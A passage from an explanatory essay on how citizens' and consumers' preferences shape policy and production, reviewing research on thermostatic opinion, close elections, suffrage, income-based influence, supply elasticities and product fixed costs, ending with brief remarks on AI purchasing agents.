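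When defence appropriations rose by 1%, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points. This result rests on only 15 years of data, but leaving out the two years with the largest increases barely changed it. When total social appropriations rose by 1%, net support for social programmes fell by just 0.18 points. Except in the case of welfare, people showed no reliable reaction to appropriations for individual programmes. They seem to have noticed whether social spending as a whole was rising or falling, so here total social spending predicts opinion better than spending on each programme does.

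He also estimated that the level of appropriations people wanted grew by about 4% a year for defence and 8% for social programmes, other things being equal. A public like this may want more spending every year even if its government responds. If the amount the town wanted rose by $2 every year and the council still closed half the gap, spending would eventually rise by $2 a year too, but stay $4 behind. A permanent majority for "more" is therefore weak evidence that a government isn't responding.

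### Comparing three countries

Soroka and Wlezien estimated both equations for domestic spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, using 26, 18 and 14 years of data respectively. One point of net support adds d₁ to spending, which then lowers net support by −b₁ × d₁ points. This product is the share of a gap that closes each year. The units of money cancel, so the share can be compared between countries with budgets of different sizes. If s is this share, half of a gap closes in log 0.5 / log(1 − s) years.

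| | Fall in net support per extra billion spent | Extra billions spent per point of net support | Share of gap closed each year | Time to close half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.18 points | 1.66 | 31% | 2 years |
| Britain | 0.75 | 0.39 | 29% | 2 years |
| Canada | 0.33 | 0.28 | 9% | 7 years |

(Money is in Canadian dollars at 1992 prices.)

They suggest that institutions explain the differences. In a federal country, several governments spend on the same service, which makes it harder for people to see what any of them is doing. In a parliamentary system, the legislature has less power to correct a government that departs from public opinion. The United States has only the first of these disadvantages, Britain only the second, and Canada both. The explanation is plausible, but three countries are too few to test it.

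The shares are also imprecise. If the two estimates for each country are treated as independent, their standard errors imply rough 95% ranges of 19% to 42% for the United States, 7% to 52% for Britain and 0% to 19% for Canada. The difference between the United States and Canada is therefore fairly well supported, but that between Britain and Canada could be due to chance.

Some results depend on which other variables the equations include. When Soroka and Wlezien left public debt out of the equation, each extra point of net support for defence was associated with an extra $0.47 billion of American defence spending, but this fell to $0.09 billion, which could be chance, when they included debt. They left it out because debt is closely tied to which party governs and had an implausible positive effect on domestic spending. When they measured appropriations instead of money spent, the link between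 support and defence funding was clear even with debt included.

A deeper problem is that researchers measure net support in percentage points and spending in money. On a common scale, one unit of extra policy would reduce the wish for more by exactly one unit if the amount people wanted stayed the same. Without a common scale, researchers can't tell whether the wish for more fell because people got more of what they wanted or because they lowered their hopes. The town's wish for more would fall from $10 to $5 if the council spent $5 more, but also if it spent $2 more and residents wanted $3 less.

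### Where the thermostat fails

The model doesn't work for every policy. Wlezien found no reliable reaction to American spending on foreign aid, space exploration or crime, and thought people had learned little about those decisions. In Canada, Soroka and Wlezien found that people reacted to spending on welfare and the environment, but not reliably to spending on health, education or transport. Canadians did react on health and education when the measure was the movement shared across social programmes.

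Governments can also respond to opinion in general without responding on each subject. Among domestic programmes in Britain, only health spending reliably followed net support for that programme. But total domestic spending closely followed average net support. Each point of average support added £133 million, while the separate estimates for health, education and transport add up to £78 million. Soroka and Wlezien infer that ministers give more to health in some years and to education or transport in others. People who want better schools may therefore get better hospitals, which counts as responsiveness only if the outcome variable is total spending.

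### State policy since the 1930s

When policy responds slowly to opinion, much of the effect can take longer to appear than most studies last. If policy closed 5% of the remaining gap each year, it would close only 23% of the original gap in five years but 64% in twenty. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) tested whether the liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in the liberalism of its policies. Their data covered the American states from 1936 to 2014, long enough to observe such slow effects.

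Caughey and Warshaw found that state policy responded to public opinion on economic issues and especially on social ones. Large shifts in policy came from small steps over many years. Responsiveness also increased over the period they studied. The party in control of a state's government accounted for only a fraction of the effect, so they conclude that much of it comes from officials who adapt while in office.

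This differs from Matsusaka's finding that representation comes mainly from voters choosing like-minded legislators. The two findings may be partly compatible. Voters can replace a legislator with someone from the same party whose views are closer to theirs, so a small role for party control doesn't by itself show that incumbent legislators changed their positions.

Caughey and Warshaw also found that direct democracy did not seem to affect responsiveness, whereas Matsusaka found that policy agreed with majorities more often in states with the initiative. Both can be right, because policy can be more congruent with opinion without being more responsive to it.

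### People who misjudge what the government does

The thermostatic model requires the public to notice changes in policy, yet many people know little about public spending. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, an interview about the model, Soroka accepts that research describing the public as uninformed is partly correct, but says that public preferences as a whole often respond sensibly to policy.

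This is possible because a few informed people can move the total. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residents follow the budget, and a rise in library spending changes all their answers from "too little" to "about right". Net support falls by 10 points even if the other 900 notice nothing.

When opinion reacts to policy, the signal comes mainly from people who pay attention, and they may want different things from everyone else. Wlezien found that better-educated Americans reacted more strongly to social appropriations, though reactions to defence appropriations were similar at all levels of education. A government could respond well to net support even if the signal about whether it had done enough came mostly from educated people.

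Errors that many people share are more serious because they don't cancel out. If residents want library spending to rise by $10 per person but notice only half of any increase, they will keep asking for more until it has risen by $20. The first-year gain is still $5, but a council that trusted its surveys would eventually overspend by $10 per person, and residents would believe spending had risen by only the $10 they wanted.

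### Opinion that follows party leaders

Leaders may also create the opinions they later appear to obey. If a mayor plans a larger library, persuades residents to want one and then builds it, the residents' wish precedes the policy, just as the model predicts. Soroka and Wlezien acknowledge that politicians and the public may both be responding to something else. For defence, this could be a foreign threat.

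If people simply endorsed whatever their leaders did, they would want more of a policy as leaders expanded it. In the surveys, people instead wanted less of a policy as it expanded, and Wlezien points out that any such endorsement would make this thermostatic behaviour harder to detect. He also found that people weren't reacting only to the president's party, as they might have if they assumed that Republicans always raise defence spending and Democrats always cut it.

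These are good answers to the claim that people come to approve of policies after they are enacted. They don't rule out persuasion beforehand, because residents the mayor had persuaded to want a library would also stop asking for one once it opened.

In a reply to Wlezien's later work, Scudder and Grillos question whether such influence is always a defect. They argue that fair public debate should change some people's minds, and that elected officials may lead opinion in more democratic directions. They therefore think it is healthy for preferences to depend somewhat on policy, and they would not judge a government by either zero responsiveness or perfect agreement.

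Opinion that originates with leaders can still have influence. Residents' opinion decided the matter if the mayor would have dropped her library plan had she failed to persuade them, but not if she would have built the library anyway. To find out which is true, researchers need a change in opinion that the mayor didn't cause, which they try to get from experiments and natural experiments.

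## Estimating the effect of voters' preferences on policy

In countries where more citizens want the government to provide jobs and reduce income differences, governments tend to spend more on welfare. Brooks and Manza concluded in *Why Welfare States Persist* (2007) that citizens' preferences strongly influence this spending. But people may also support a generous welfare state because they grew up with one. The same correlation could arise if leaders persuade citizens, or if something else, such as a recession, affects both preferences and spending.

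Researchers therefore look for changes that neither leaders nor events brought about. Such changes rarely affect what people want. They more often affect a party's chances, whose votes count or what officials know about opinion. A study's result means different things depending on which of these varied, especially if the study finds no effect:

| What varies | Why there might be no effect |
|---|---|
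| A party's chance of winning | Candidates follow their own views whatever their chances |
| Whose votes count | Officials ignore the new voters, or the new voters want what others already wanted |
| What officials know about opinion | Officials ignore opinion, or they already knew what people wanted |
| What people want | Officials ignore opinion, or too few people changed their minds |

### Close elections

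*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) distinguishes two ways voters can influence a legislature. They elect policies when they replace its members, and they affect policies when candidates take more popular positions in order to win and then vote accordingly. If candidates can make credible promises, a candidate with weak support has reason to promise moderate policies, while one with strong support can be more partisan. If voters don't believe such promises, winners vote according to their own views, however likely they were to win.

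To test this, Lee and colleagues needed some candidates to have better chances than others for reasons unrelated to their districts' politics. They used 915 US House elections from 1946 to 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48% and 52% of the two-party vote. Chance largely decides who wins such close elections, and the winning party then has an advantage at the next one because it already holds the seat.

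They measured members' voting records with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The group picks about 20 important votes in each Congress and scores members from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more liberal records. A narrow Democratic win can raise the district's score after the next election in two ways:

total effect = (difference between the parties' scores × increase in the Democrats' chance of winning next time) + change in how candidates of each party would vote.

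The first term is the "elect" component and the second is the "affect" component. Lee and colleagues estimated them as follows:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on the score after the next election | 21.2 points | 1.9 |
| Difference between the parties' scores | 47.6 points | 1.3 |
| Increase in the Democrats' chance of winning next time | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| "Elect" component (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 points | 2.2 |
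| "Affect" component (the remainder) | −1.6 points | 2.0 |

The rough 95% range for the "affect" component is −5.6 to 2.3 points, so candidates adapting to their chances of winning could account for at most slightly more than a tenth of the total effect. The method seems sound, since districts that Democrats narrowly won and those that Republicans narrowly won had similar scores before the election (a gap of 3.5 points, with a standard error of 5.6). Button (2018), in *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”*, reached the same conclusions with newer statistical methods and data up to the 2012 election.

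However, the close elections changed which party held the seat, not what voters wanted. They show that candidates don't become more moderate when their chances of winning are worse, but they don't show that candidates would ignore a change in their district's opinion. If voters moved to the left, for example, they might choose different candidates in the primaries. Lee and colleagues take candidates' own views as given, and acknowledge that primaries may make each party's nominee represent that party's voters.

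*How Do Voters Matter?* studies something closer to a change in preferences. After each census, states redraw congressional districts, which gives some representatives more Democratic voters and others fewer. Using boundary changes from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, the paper finds that a larger share of Democrats in a district causes more left-wing votes in Congress, partly because the district is more likely to elect a Democrat and partly because individual representatives vote differently.

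These results are compatible if representatives respond to who their voters are but not to how safe their seats are. But the evidence on redistricting is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which new boundaries made little difference to how members voted. Redistricting also replaces some voters instead of changing anyone's mind, and the new voters may come with different donors and local party organisations.

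### Extending the vote

Other studies examine what happens when more people's votes count. Suppose that policy Y is a weighted average of what one group wants, A, and what everyone else wants, B:

Y = wA + (1 − w)B.

Here w is the group's influence. Giving the group the vote raises w, so it changes policy by

Δw × (A − B).

If the group's members change their minds, policy changes by w × ΔA instead. Giving the vote to a group that wants the same as everyone else can therefore have no effect on policy, even if policy would follow the group's wishes if they changed.

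American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) compares these dates with sudden changes in legislators' behaviour, public spending and child deaths. Legislators' voting changed immediately after women gained the vote, and local spending on public health rose sharply. The money paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

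Unlike most research on representation, this study traces the effect of voters to a condition that people care about. The sudden timing makes slow changes, such as rising incomes, an unlikely explanation. Women were already leading advocates of household hygiene through charities, so a surge in their organising might have both won them the vote and led to the health campaigns. But that surge would have had to come at the right time in state after state.

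*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) studied people who could already vote but often failed to cast a valid ballot. Brazil's paper ballots required voters to write a candidate's name or number, but 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. Electronic voting machines made voting easier by guiding voters through each step, showing candidates' photographs and warning them when a number was wrong.

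In 1998, there were too few machines for the whole country, so the authorities used them only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Officials had counted these voters two years earlier and announced the cutoff only a few months before the election, so municipalities had little chance to manipulate their numbers. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above the cutoff with those just below it:

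| Effect of electronic voting in 1998 | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid votes as a share of turnout | +11.8 percentage points | 1.5 |
| Turnout as a share of registered voters | −0.5 points | 1.9 |
| Average position of the parties voted for, from 0 (left) to 10 (right) | −0.22 | 0.10 |

Below the cutoff, about 78% of votes were valid. The machines raised this share by 14.7 points in municipalities with high illiteracy and by 9.2 points in the others, which suggests that they mainly helped less educated voters. Fujiwara found no significant difference at the cutoff in 1994, when every municipality used paper, or in 2002, when all of them used machines. The shift to the left is less certain, because it was smaller and statistically insignificant when he compared only municipalities very close to the cutoff.

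To find the effect on policy, he had to compare states, because the 1998 election chose state and federal officials. Suppose that a complete switch to electronic voting raises health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points, which is Fujiwara's estimate. States with different shares of voters above the cutoff would then gain at different times:

| | State with 80% of voters above the cutoff | State with 30% above the cutoff |
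|---|---|---|
| Voters who switched to machines in 1998 | 80% | 30% |
| Rise in health care's share after 1998 | 2.7 points | 1.0 |
| Voters who switched to machines in 2002 | 20% | 70% |
| Rise in health care's share after 2002 | 0.7 points | 2.4 |

Health care's share would rise faster in the first state after 1998 and in the second after 2002. Any other cause would have to produce the same reversal at the same time. Fujiwara found this pattern in health spending and in the health of mothers and babies. Among mothers who had not completed primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by 0.5 points. He found no such effects for more educated mothers.

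The effect on spending is surprisingly large. Near the cutoff, voters whose ballots would otherwise have been invalid cast about 13% of all valid votes (11.8 out of 89.8). If budgets reflected the average wish of everyone whose vote counted, these voters would have to want health care's share of the budget to be about 26 points higher than other voters did. That seems implausible, since a rise of 3.4 points increased health spending by about a third. A fairly small group can have influence out of proportion to its size if other voters are evenly divided, but the estimate may also be too high, because it comes from only 27 states.

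The machines may also have affected electoral fraud. *Free or fair elections?* points out that electronic voting stopped people from adding votes to the tally sheets after polls had closed, but made voting more than once relatively more attractive. Fujiwara found little evidence that fraud explains the increase in valid votes, but some of the effect on policy could still come from more honest counting. He also can't tell whether the new voters changed politicians' behaviour or elected different politicians, because both could have happened at once.

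### Telling officials what people want

Officials may fail to follow opinion because they don't know what it is. Butler and Nickerson tested this in a field experiment (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal that the state legislature was considering in a 2008 special session, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

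Because Butler and Nickerson assigned the information at random, neither persuasion by leaders nor a common cause can explain the difference. But the experiment involved one proposal in a legislature with only 112 members. The proposal may also have been unusually likely to show an effect, because legislators might not have had firm views on it or known what their constituents thought.

Kalla and Porter tried something similar on a much larger scale in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked, despite repeated efforts to reach them, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents wanted.

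Kalla and Porter's experiment didn't improve legislators' understanding of public opinion, so its failure doesn't show that they would ignore opinion if they understood it. The two experiments also delivered information differently. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a survey result about a decision they were about to make, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to seek out a summary covering several issues.

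Neither result measures how sensitive policy is to preferences. If the council of the four-option town always knew what residents wanted and always delivered it, sending the council a survey would have no effect, even though residents would have full control. If the council wanted to obey residents but didn't know what they wanted, the same survey would have a large effect, which would be a sign that residents had previously had little influence.

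### Rich and average citizens

No experiment has separated the influence of rich and average citizens on national policy, so the debate depends on regressions. The best-known are from Gilens and Page's 2014 study, which uses 1,779 proposed changes to American policy that appeared in surveys between 1981 and 2002. For each change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with average incomes and among the affluent, defined as people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded interest groups' positions and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

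Average citizens' support, considered alone, predicted whether a change would happen. But when Gilens and Page included all three influences in the same regression, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient for average citizens was only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Taken at face value, these figures mean average citizens had almost no influence of their own.

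The preferences of average and affluent citizens have a correlation of 0.78 in these data. A regression on one group's preferences alone would therefore be misleading, as with the council that always sides with richer residents. Including both groups solves this problem but makes the estimates less precise. The correlation multiplies their standard errors by about 1.6, though with 1,779 cases the errors remain fairly small.

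Including both groups in the regression doesn't help if something else drives policy. Suppose officials do whatever they want, and their wishes have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the affluent and 0.39 with those of average citizens. With all wishes measured in standard deviations, a regression that includes both groups but not the officials gives a coefficient of 0.5 for the affluent and 0 for average citizens, although neither group has any influence.

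In Denmark, spending seemed to follow the wishes of people with higher incomes more closely than those of other people. Elkjær (2020) suggested that this is because people with higher incomes know more about the economy, and so tend to want what governments would do anyway. Researchers could test this by controlling for officials' own preferences, but they rarely have good data on them. They can more easily control for economic conditions and the governing party.

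Controlling for the governing party can reveal when policy matches public opinion by coincidence, but it can also hide citizens' influence. If citizens get the policy they want by electing a party that favours it, the estimate leaves out that influence. Similarly, Gilens and Page's regression controls for interest groups, so its coefficient of 0.03 for average citizens excludes any influence they have through groups that act on their behalf.

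Measurement error can also make equal influence look unequal. Suppose policy responds equally to both groups, with a coefficient of 0.5 for each, and their true wishes have a correlation of 0.78. If a survey measures the wishes of the affluent perfectly, but a fifth of the variation in its figures for average citizens is noise, the regression gives these results:

| | True coefficient | Estimated coefficient |
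|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.50 | 0.65 |

If the figures for average citizens are noisy, the regression credits the affluent with some of average citizens' influence, because the preferences of the affluent help to predict what average citizens really want. Noise in the figures for the affluent would have the opposite effect, and is more likely in practice because surveys include fewer people with high incomes. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens also allowed for measurement errors that the groups share, and still found that influence was unequal. Noise alone therefore probably does not explain the low coefficient for average citizens, though any correction depends on a good estimate of how much noise there is.

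Even with perfect measurement, nobody could divide the credit for policy between the groups, just as nobody could divide it between the residents and councillors who read the same newspaper. If both groups have a coefficient of 0.5 and their preferences have a correlation of 0.78, the variation unique to each group accounts for 11% of the variation in policy that the two groups explain together. The remaining 78% comes from the variation they share.

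Some critics have looked only at cases where the groups disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found 185 proposals on which most middle-income people and most affluent people took opposite sides, and reported that each side won about half the time. They considered this more encouraging than earlier research.

But dropping nine-tenths of the proposals made the standard errors four or five times as large, so the estimates could no longer distinguish equal influence from very unequal influence. In the cases where the two majorities agreed, Branham and colleagues did find strong evidence of unequal influence. (This is possible because support within each group can still vary, for instance from 51% to 90%.)

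An even split of victories also wouldn't show that the groups had equal influence. Officials who rejected every proposal would split the victories evenly if each group opposed half of the disputed proposals.

In another study, Wlezien and Soroka estimated how American spending in six areas responded to the preferences of three income groups. Only 3 of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, and Wlezien and Soroka concluded that policymakers seemed to be guided by the median voter as much as by anyone else. But on average, the estimates for the rich were almost 50% larger than those for the middle group, and those for the poor were slightly negative. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether the three groups had equal influence.

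In a different reply, Soroka and Wlezien accepted that influence may be unequal but argued that income groups' preferences often differ so little that policy ends up in much the same place whichever group officials follow. Gilens answered that on some important and prominent issues, affluent people and interest groups had pushed policy away from what the majority wanted. Both claims can be true, since an average over hundreds of proposals may hide a few large conflicts.

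Studies of other rich democracies have also found that policy responds more to people with higher incomes, so America's campaign finance rules are unlikely to be the main cause of this pattern. There is fairly strong evidence that affluent people's preferences predict policy better than average citizens' preferences do. The claim that average citizens have no influence is much less secure, because it depends on which other causes the regression includes. These studies also don't show how much influence the very rich have. People at the 90th percentile are far less wealthy than those at the very top, whose preferences nobody has measured across enough issues.

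### Effects for some towns and some wishes

Even an ideal experiment on preferences would estimate an effect for particular places. Suppose canvassers promote libraries in a random half of many towns. In 30% of these towns, they turn a majority against a library into a majority for one, and the share of towns that fund a library rises by 15 percentage points. If canvassing influences councils only by changing the majority's view, and never turns a majority against a library, the effect of majority opinion is

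0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.

Statisticians call this a local average treatment effect, because it is an average over the towns whose majority the canvassers changed. These would mostly be towns where opinion was closely divided. Councils might respond differently in towns where 80% of residents opposed a library, but canvassing would rarely change the majority there. Close elections and Brazil's voting machines have similar limits. The estimates for individual districts apply to evenly divided districts, and those for individual municipalities apply to municipalities with about 40,500 voters.

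Such an effect also covers only the wishes that the experiment compares. For example, one town's council might always obey residents, while another's only ever builds a library or repairs roads. If canvassers change residents' favourite from roads to a library in both towns, both councils will switch to a library. The effect is 1 in both towns, although residents have a capacity of 2 bits in the first and only 1 bit in the second.

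To tell the councils apart, canvassers would also have to make residents want a park or a bus line. Most real studies compare only two conditions, such as a Democratic or a Republican win, and often reduce policy to a single score, so they can't show more than 1 bit of control, however many options people could choose from.

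## What consumers want and what firms produce

Shoppers choose among far more options than voters do, and they don't have to agree with each other. If 30% of a town's residents want brown bread and the rest want white, a bakery can sell both, whereas a council that can fund only one project can't also fund the one the minority prefers.

The economist William Hutt called consumers' power over production "consumers' sovereignty" in a 1936 book. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, explains that the idea rests on an analogy between buying goods and voting, and that Hutt used it as an ideal for judging economic systems. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, writes that Hutt cared mainly about who holds power and paid little attention to efficiency or consumers' welfare. Consumers' sovereignty can therefore be read as the causal claim that firms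 would produce something else if consumers wanted something else.

### Wanting less and buying less

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would purchase at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that firms would sell. The price settles where the two quantities are equal. The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity buyers would purchase when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in the quantity firms would sell.

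People can buy less of something without wanting it less. When avian flu kills laying hens, eggs become expensive and shoppers buy fewer of them. They move along their demand curve without changing their preferences. If they start to worry about cholesterol, they buy fewer eggs at every price, so the curve itself shifts. Schmit and Kaiser, in *Egg Advertising, Dietary Cholesterol Concerns, and U.S. Consumer Demand*, estimated that such worries explained most of the change in American egg demand from 1987 to 1995. Only a shift can reflect a change in preferences, but changes in income, population or the prices of other goods also shift the curve.

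Records of prices and sales don't show whether a change began with consumers' tastes or with production. *Americans Really Like Eggs* uses avian flu to argue that egg purchases respond little to price. This is reasonable because disease, not taste, changed production. If changing tastes had driven production, the graph of prices and quantities would have sloped upwards and traced the supply curve.

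Someone who knows the elasticity of demand can separate the effect of a price change from a shift in demand. If the elasticity is 0.4 and the price of beef rises by 10%, purchases should fall by 4%. If they fall by 13%, the other 9 points come from a shift in demand.

### How far output follows a shift

Let s be the elasticity of supply and d the elasticity of demand, both written as positive numbers. Suppose buyers come to want a% more of a product at every price, and this raises its price by p%. For small changes,

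change in the quantity buyers want = a − d × p

change in the quantity firms offer = s × p.

The two must be equal, so p = a / (s + d), and output changes by

a × s / (s + d).

If buyers want 10% more and the elasticity of demand is 1, the results are as follows:

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in price | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (paintings by a dead artist) | 10% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 2% |
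| 2 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

The fraction s / (s + d) therefore measures how sensitive output is to what buyers want. It can be low even when firms want to meet demand. Builders would gladly sell more houses by the sea, for example, but there is little land to build them on. The fraction tends to rise over time, because firms that can't expand this year may be able to build new factories within five years.

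### What one shopper can change

The same fraction applies when one person stops buying something. The price falls slightly, other people buy a little more, and production falls by less than the amount given up. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated the size of this effect for American farm products. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, reports these figures from a draft of their book:

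| Product given up | Fall in total consumption |
|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 pounds |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 |
| One egg | 0.91 eggs |

By the formula above, the figure for eggs means that supply is about ten times as elastic as demand, while for milk it is only about 1.3 times as elastic. These figures may underestimate the long-run effect. *How much does consumption affect production?* argues that production follows consumption roughly one for one in the long run, and that short-run elasticities are a poor guide to it. When farmers have time to build or close barns, supply is much more elastic and the fraction approaches 1.

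Some philosophers doubt that a single purchase has any effect, because stores order in bulk. McMullen and Halteman (2018) set out the usual reply in *Against Inefficacy Objections*. If a store orders 50 more chickens after every 50th sale, a shopper has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering an order of 50, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. But the shopper's influence looks negligible when measured in bits. If the shopper is equally likely to buy or not, the decision conveys roughly 0.01 bits about whether it triggers an order.

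The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that stores and wholesalers keep spare stock and throw some meat away, so a shopper can be confident that buying one chicken won't matter, just as a voter can when one candidate is far ahead. McMullen and Halteman answer that these buffers exist, but that shoppers can't tell from them whether they are near a threshold. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* judges that such attempts to show that individuals make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive.

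McMullen and Halteman's argument seems stronger. If a million people giving up a pound of chicken each would reduce production by 760,000 pounds, the average effect is 0.76 pounds per person. A shopper has reason to expect a smaller effect only if they know something that sets their purchase apart from the others.

### Ageing and new medicines

Elasticities describe how much firms make of products that already exist. Consumers may also influence what firms invent, but this is harder to study because a large market can be the result of a good invention as well as the reason for it.

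Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers to get around this problem. They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated the share of income that each age group spends on each category. They then held these shares fixed and let only the total income of each age group change:

potential market = Σ (share of income the age group spends on the category × the group's total income).

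New drugs can't increase this measure by attracting more spending per person, because it uses a fixed share of income for each age group. Suppose people under 30 spend 0.1% of their income on a category of drugs, and everyone else spends 0.3%. If the younger group's income falls from $100 billion to $90 billion and the older group's rises from $100 billion to $120 billion, the potential market grows from $400 million to $450 million, or 12.5%.

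Between 1970 and 2000, a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4% to 6%. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, yet approvals followed the market size at the time of approval or the size expected five years later. Companies therefore seem to have anticipated demand well in advance.

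Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market grew by 1%, the number of new drugs rose by about 4%, and so did actual sales. New drugs would then be roughly proportional to sales, which makes the large effect more plausible. That interpretation is less secure than the main result, because some of the extra sales may have come from the new drugs themselves. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, measured the market by what patients, insurers and governments would spend during a drug's patent. It found a much weaker response, of about 0.25% more new drugs for a 1% larger market.

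Demand may also have less influence on the science behind new drugs. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, studied Medicare Part D, which extended public insurance for older Americans to prescription drugs. They found no effect of the larger market on biomedical research in the following decade.

None of these studies changed anyone's tastes. In Acemoglu and Linn's design, a 50-year-old wants the same drugs throughout, but the number of 50-year-olds with money to spend rises. The design therefore resembles the studies of extending the vote more than an experiment that changes what people want.

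### Products that need enough buyers

The formula for output assumes that firms can make slightly more or slightly less of a product. But many products have fixed costs, so a firm either finds enough customers to cover them or sells nothing. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) gives the example of someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food and will find a restaurant only if enough other people there want it too.

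When there are fixed costs, consumers can lose a product they still want just as much. In another of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people will eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller can survive. Then five people arrive who will eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five, and apples disappear.

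Waldfogel looked for such effects in 246 American radio markets in 1997. Black and white listeners had very different tastes. Two formats accounted for just over half of black listening but less than 2.5% of other listening. He related the number of stations aimed at each group to the size of both groups:

| | Stations aimed at black listeners | Stations aimed at white listeners |
|---|---|---|
| One million more black residents | +6.9 | −12.8 |
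| One million more white residents | −0.6 | +4.6 |

(The average market had only 700,000 people, so most real differences were much smaller than this.)

Waldfogel suggests the large negative figure arises because black listeners use stations aimed at white audiences until there are enough black listeners to support their own stations. A third of black listeners had left the other stations in markets with one station aimed at them, and two-thirds had left in markets with four or more.

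Cities with large black populations may differ in other ways that affect radio, so the negative effects are uncertain. In the published version of the study (2003), Waldfogel describes the effects between groups as much smaller than those within groups, and doesn't claim that they run in a single direction. The benefit of having many neighbours with similar tastes is better supported. In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (2016), Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel estimated that the actual mix of stations would be best only for someone who valued white listeners' welfare two to three times as much as black listeners'.

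### Dollars as votes

Hutt's comparison with voting fails most obviously because some buyers can spend more than others. If a million people would each pay $10 for a malaria drug, and 100,000 would each pay $500 for a baldness cure, the baldness cure has a market five times as large. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, companies do no research on a disease if the people who have it are too poor. They cite the economist Michael Kremer, who argues that this is why there is too little research on malaria.

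Desmarais-Tremblay reports that Hutt thought the community, made up mainly of poor people, controlled production. But poor people can outnumber rich people and still account for less of the spending. In a town where 80 households each spend $20,000 a year and 20 each spend $120,000, the richer fifth accounts for 60% of spending. The effect of consumers' wishes on production therefore depends on whose wishes change, which an average effect would hide.

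Buyers can also choose only among the products on sale. If every manufacturer stopped making phones with replaceable batteries, people would still buy phones, and sales figures would not show whether anyone missed the old ones. Markets have an advantage here over ballots drawn up by a single planner, because a competitor could offer such a phone to test whether people want one, provided it can afford to enter the market.

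### Do producers create the wants they serve?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a more fundamental objection in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. He argued that production, partly through advertising, creates many of the wants it then satisfies. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. We would applaud the man's efforts to find these goods, but if he had cultivated the demons himself, he might do better to reduce their number.

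If Galbraith is right, shifts in tastes begin with firms. The elasticities could be the same, and a shift would still raise output by s / (s + d) times its size. Consumers would be like residents whom a mayor persuades to want a library she has already planned.

In his reply, *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961), Friedrich Hayek accepted that people would not have most of their wants if nobody produced the goods that satisfy them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Few people would feel a need for novels or music if nobody had ever written any. He also argued that producers together shape what people want, but that no single producer can decide it, because each competes with the others for customers who remain free to choose.

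Hayek's first point shows that a want isn't trivial just because it is learned. It doesn't show that consumers direct production, since a want can be valuable and still originate with a seller. His second point implies that each firm's power is limited, but leaves open whether advertising as a whole leads people to want more goods at the expense of leisure or public services. Galbraith was particularly concerned that people undervalued public services.

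The egg market suggests that producers can influence what people want but not fully control it. Schmit and Kaiser found that the egg industry's advertising brought producers more than it cost, even though worries about cholesterol affected demand more. One product can't settle how much producers shape wants in general, and AI systems that persuade better than professionals may increase sellers' influence.

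### AI systems that buy, and firms that sell to them

Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to hand more of their economic decisions to AI systems, for example by letting them recommend purchases, make investments and choose suppliers. A purchasing agent that buys what the shopper would have bought is a faithful intermediary, like the system that correctly reported residents' wishes to the council.

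Small errors by AI agents that shop for people could matter a great deal when products have fixed costs. Suppose a local cheese needs 100 customers to cover its fixed costs. Sixty people insist on it, and another sixty slightly prefer it to a cheaper brand. If the second group's agents treat a slight preference as no preference and buy the cheaper brand, the cheese disappears for everyone. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas human shoppers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

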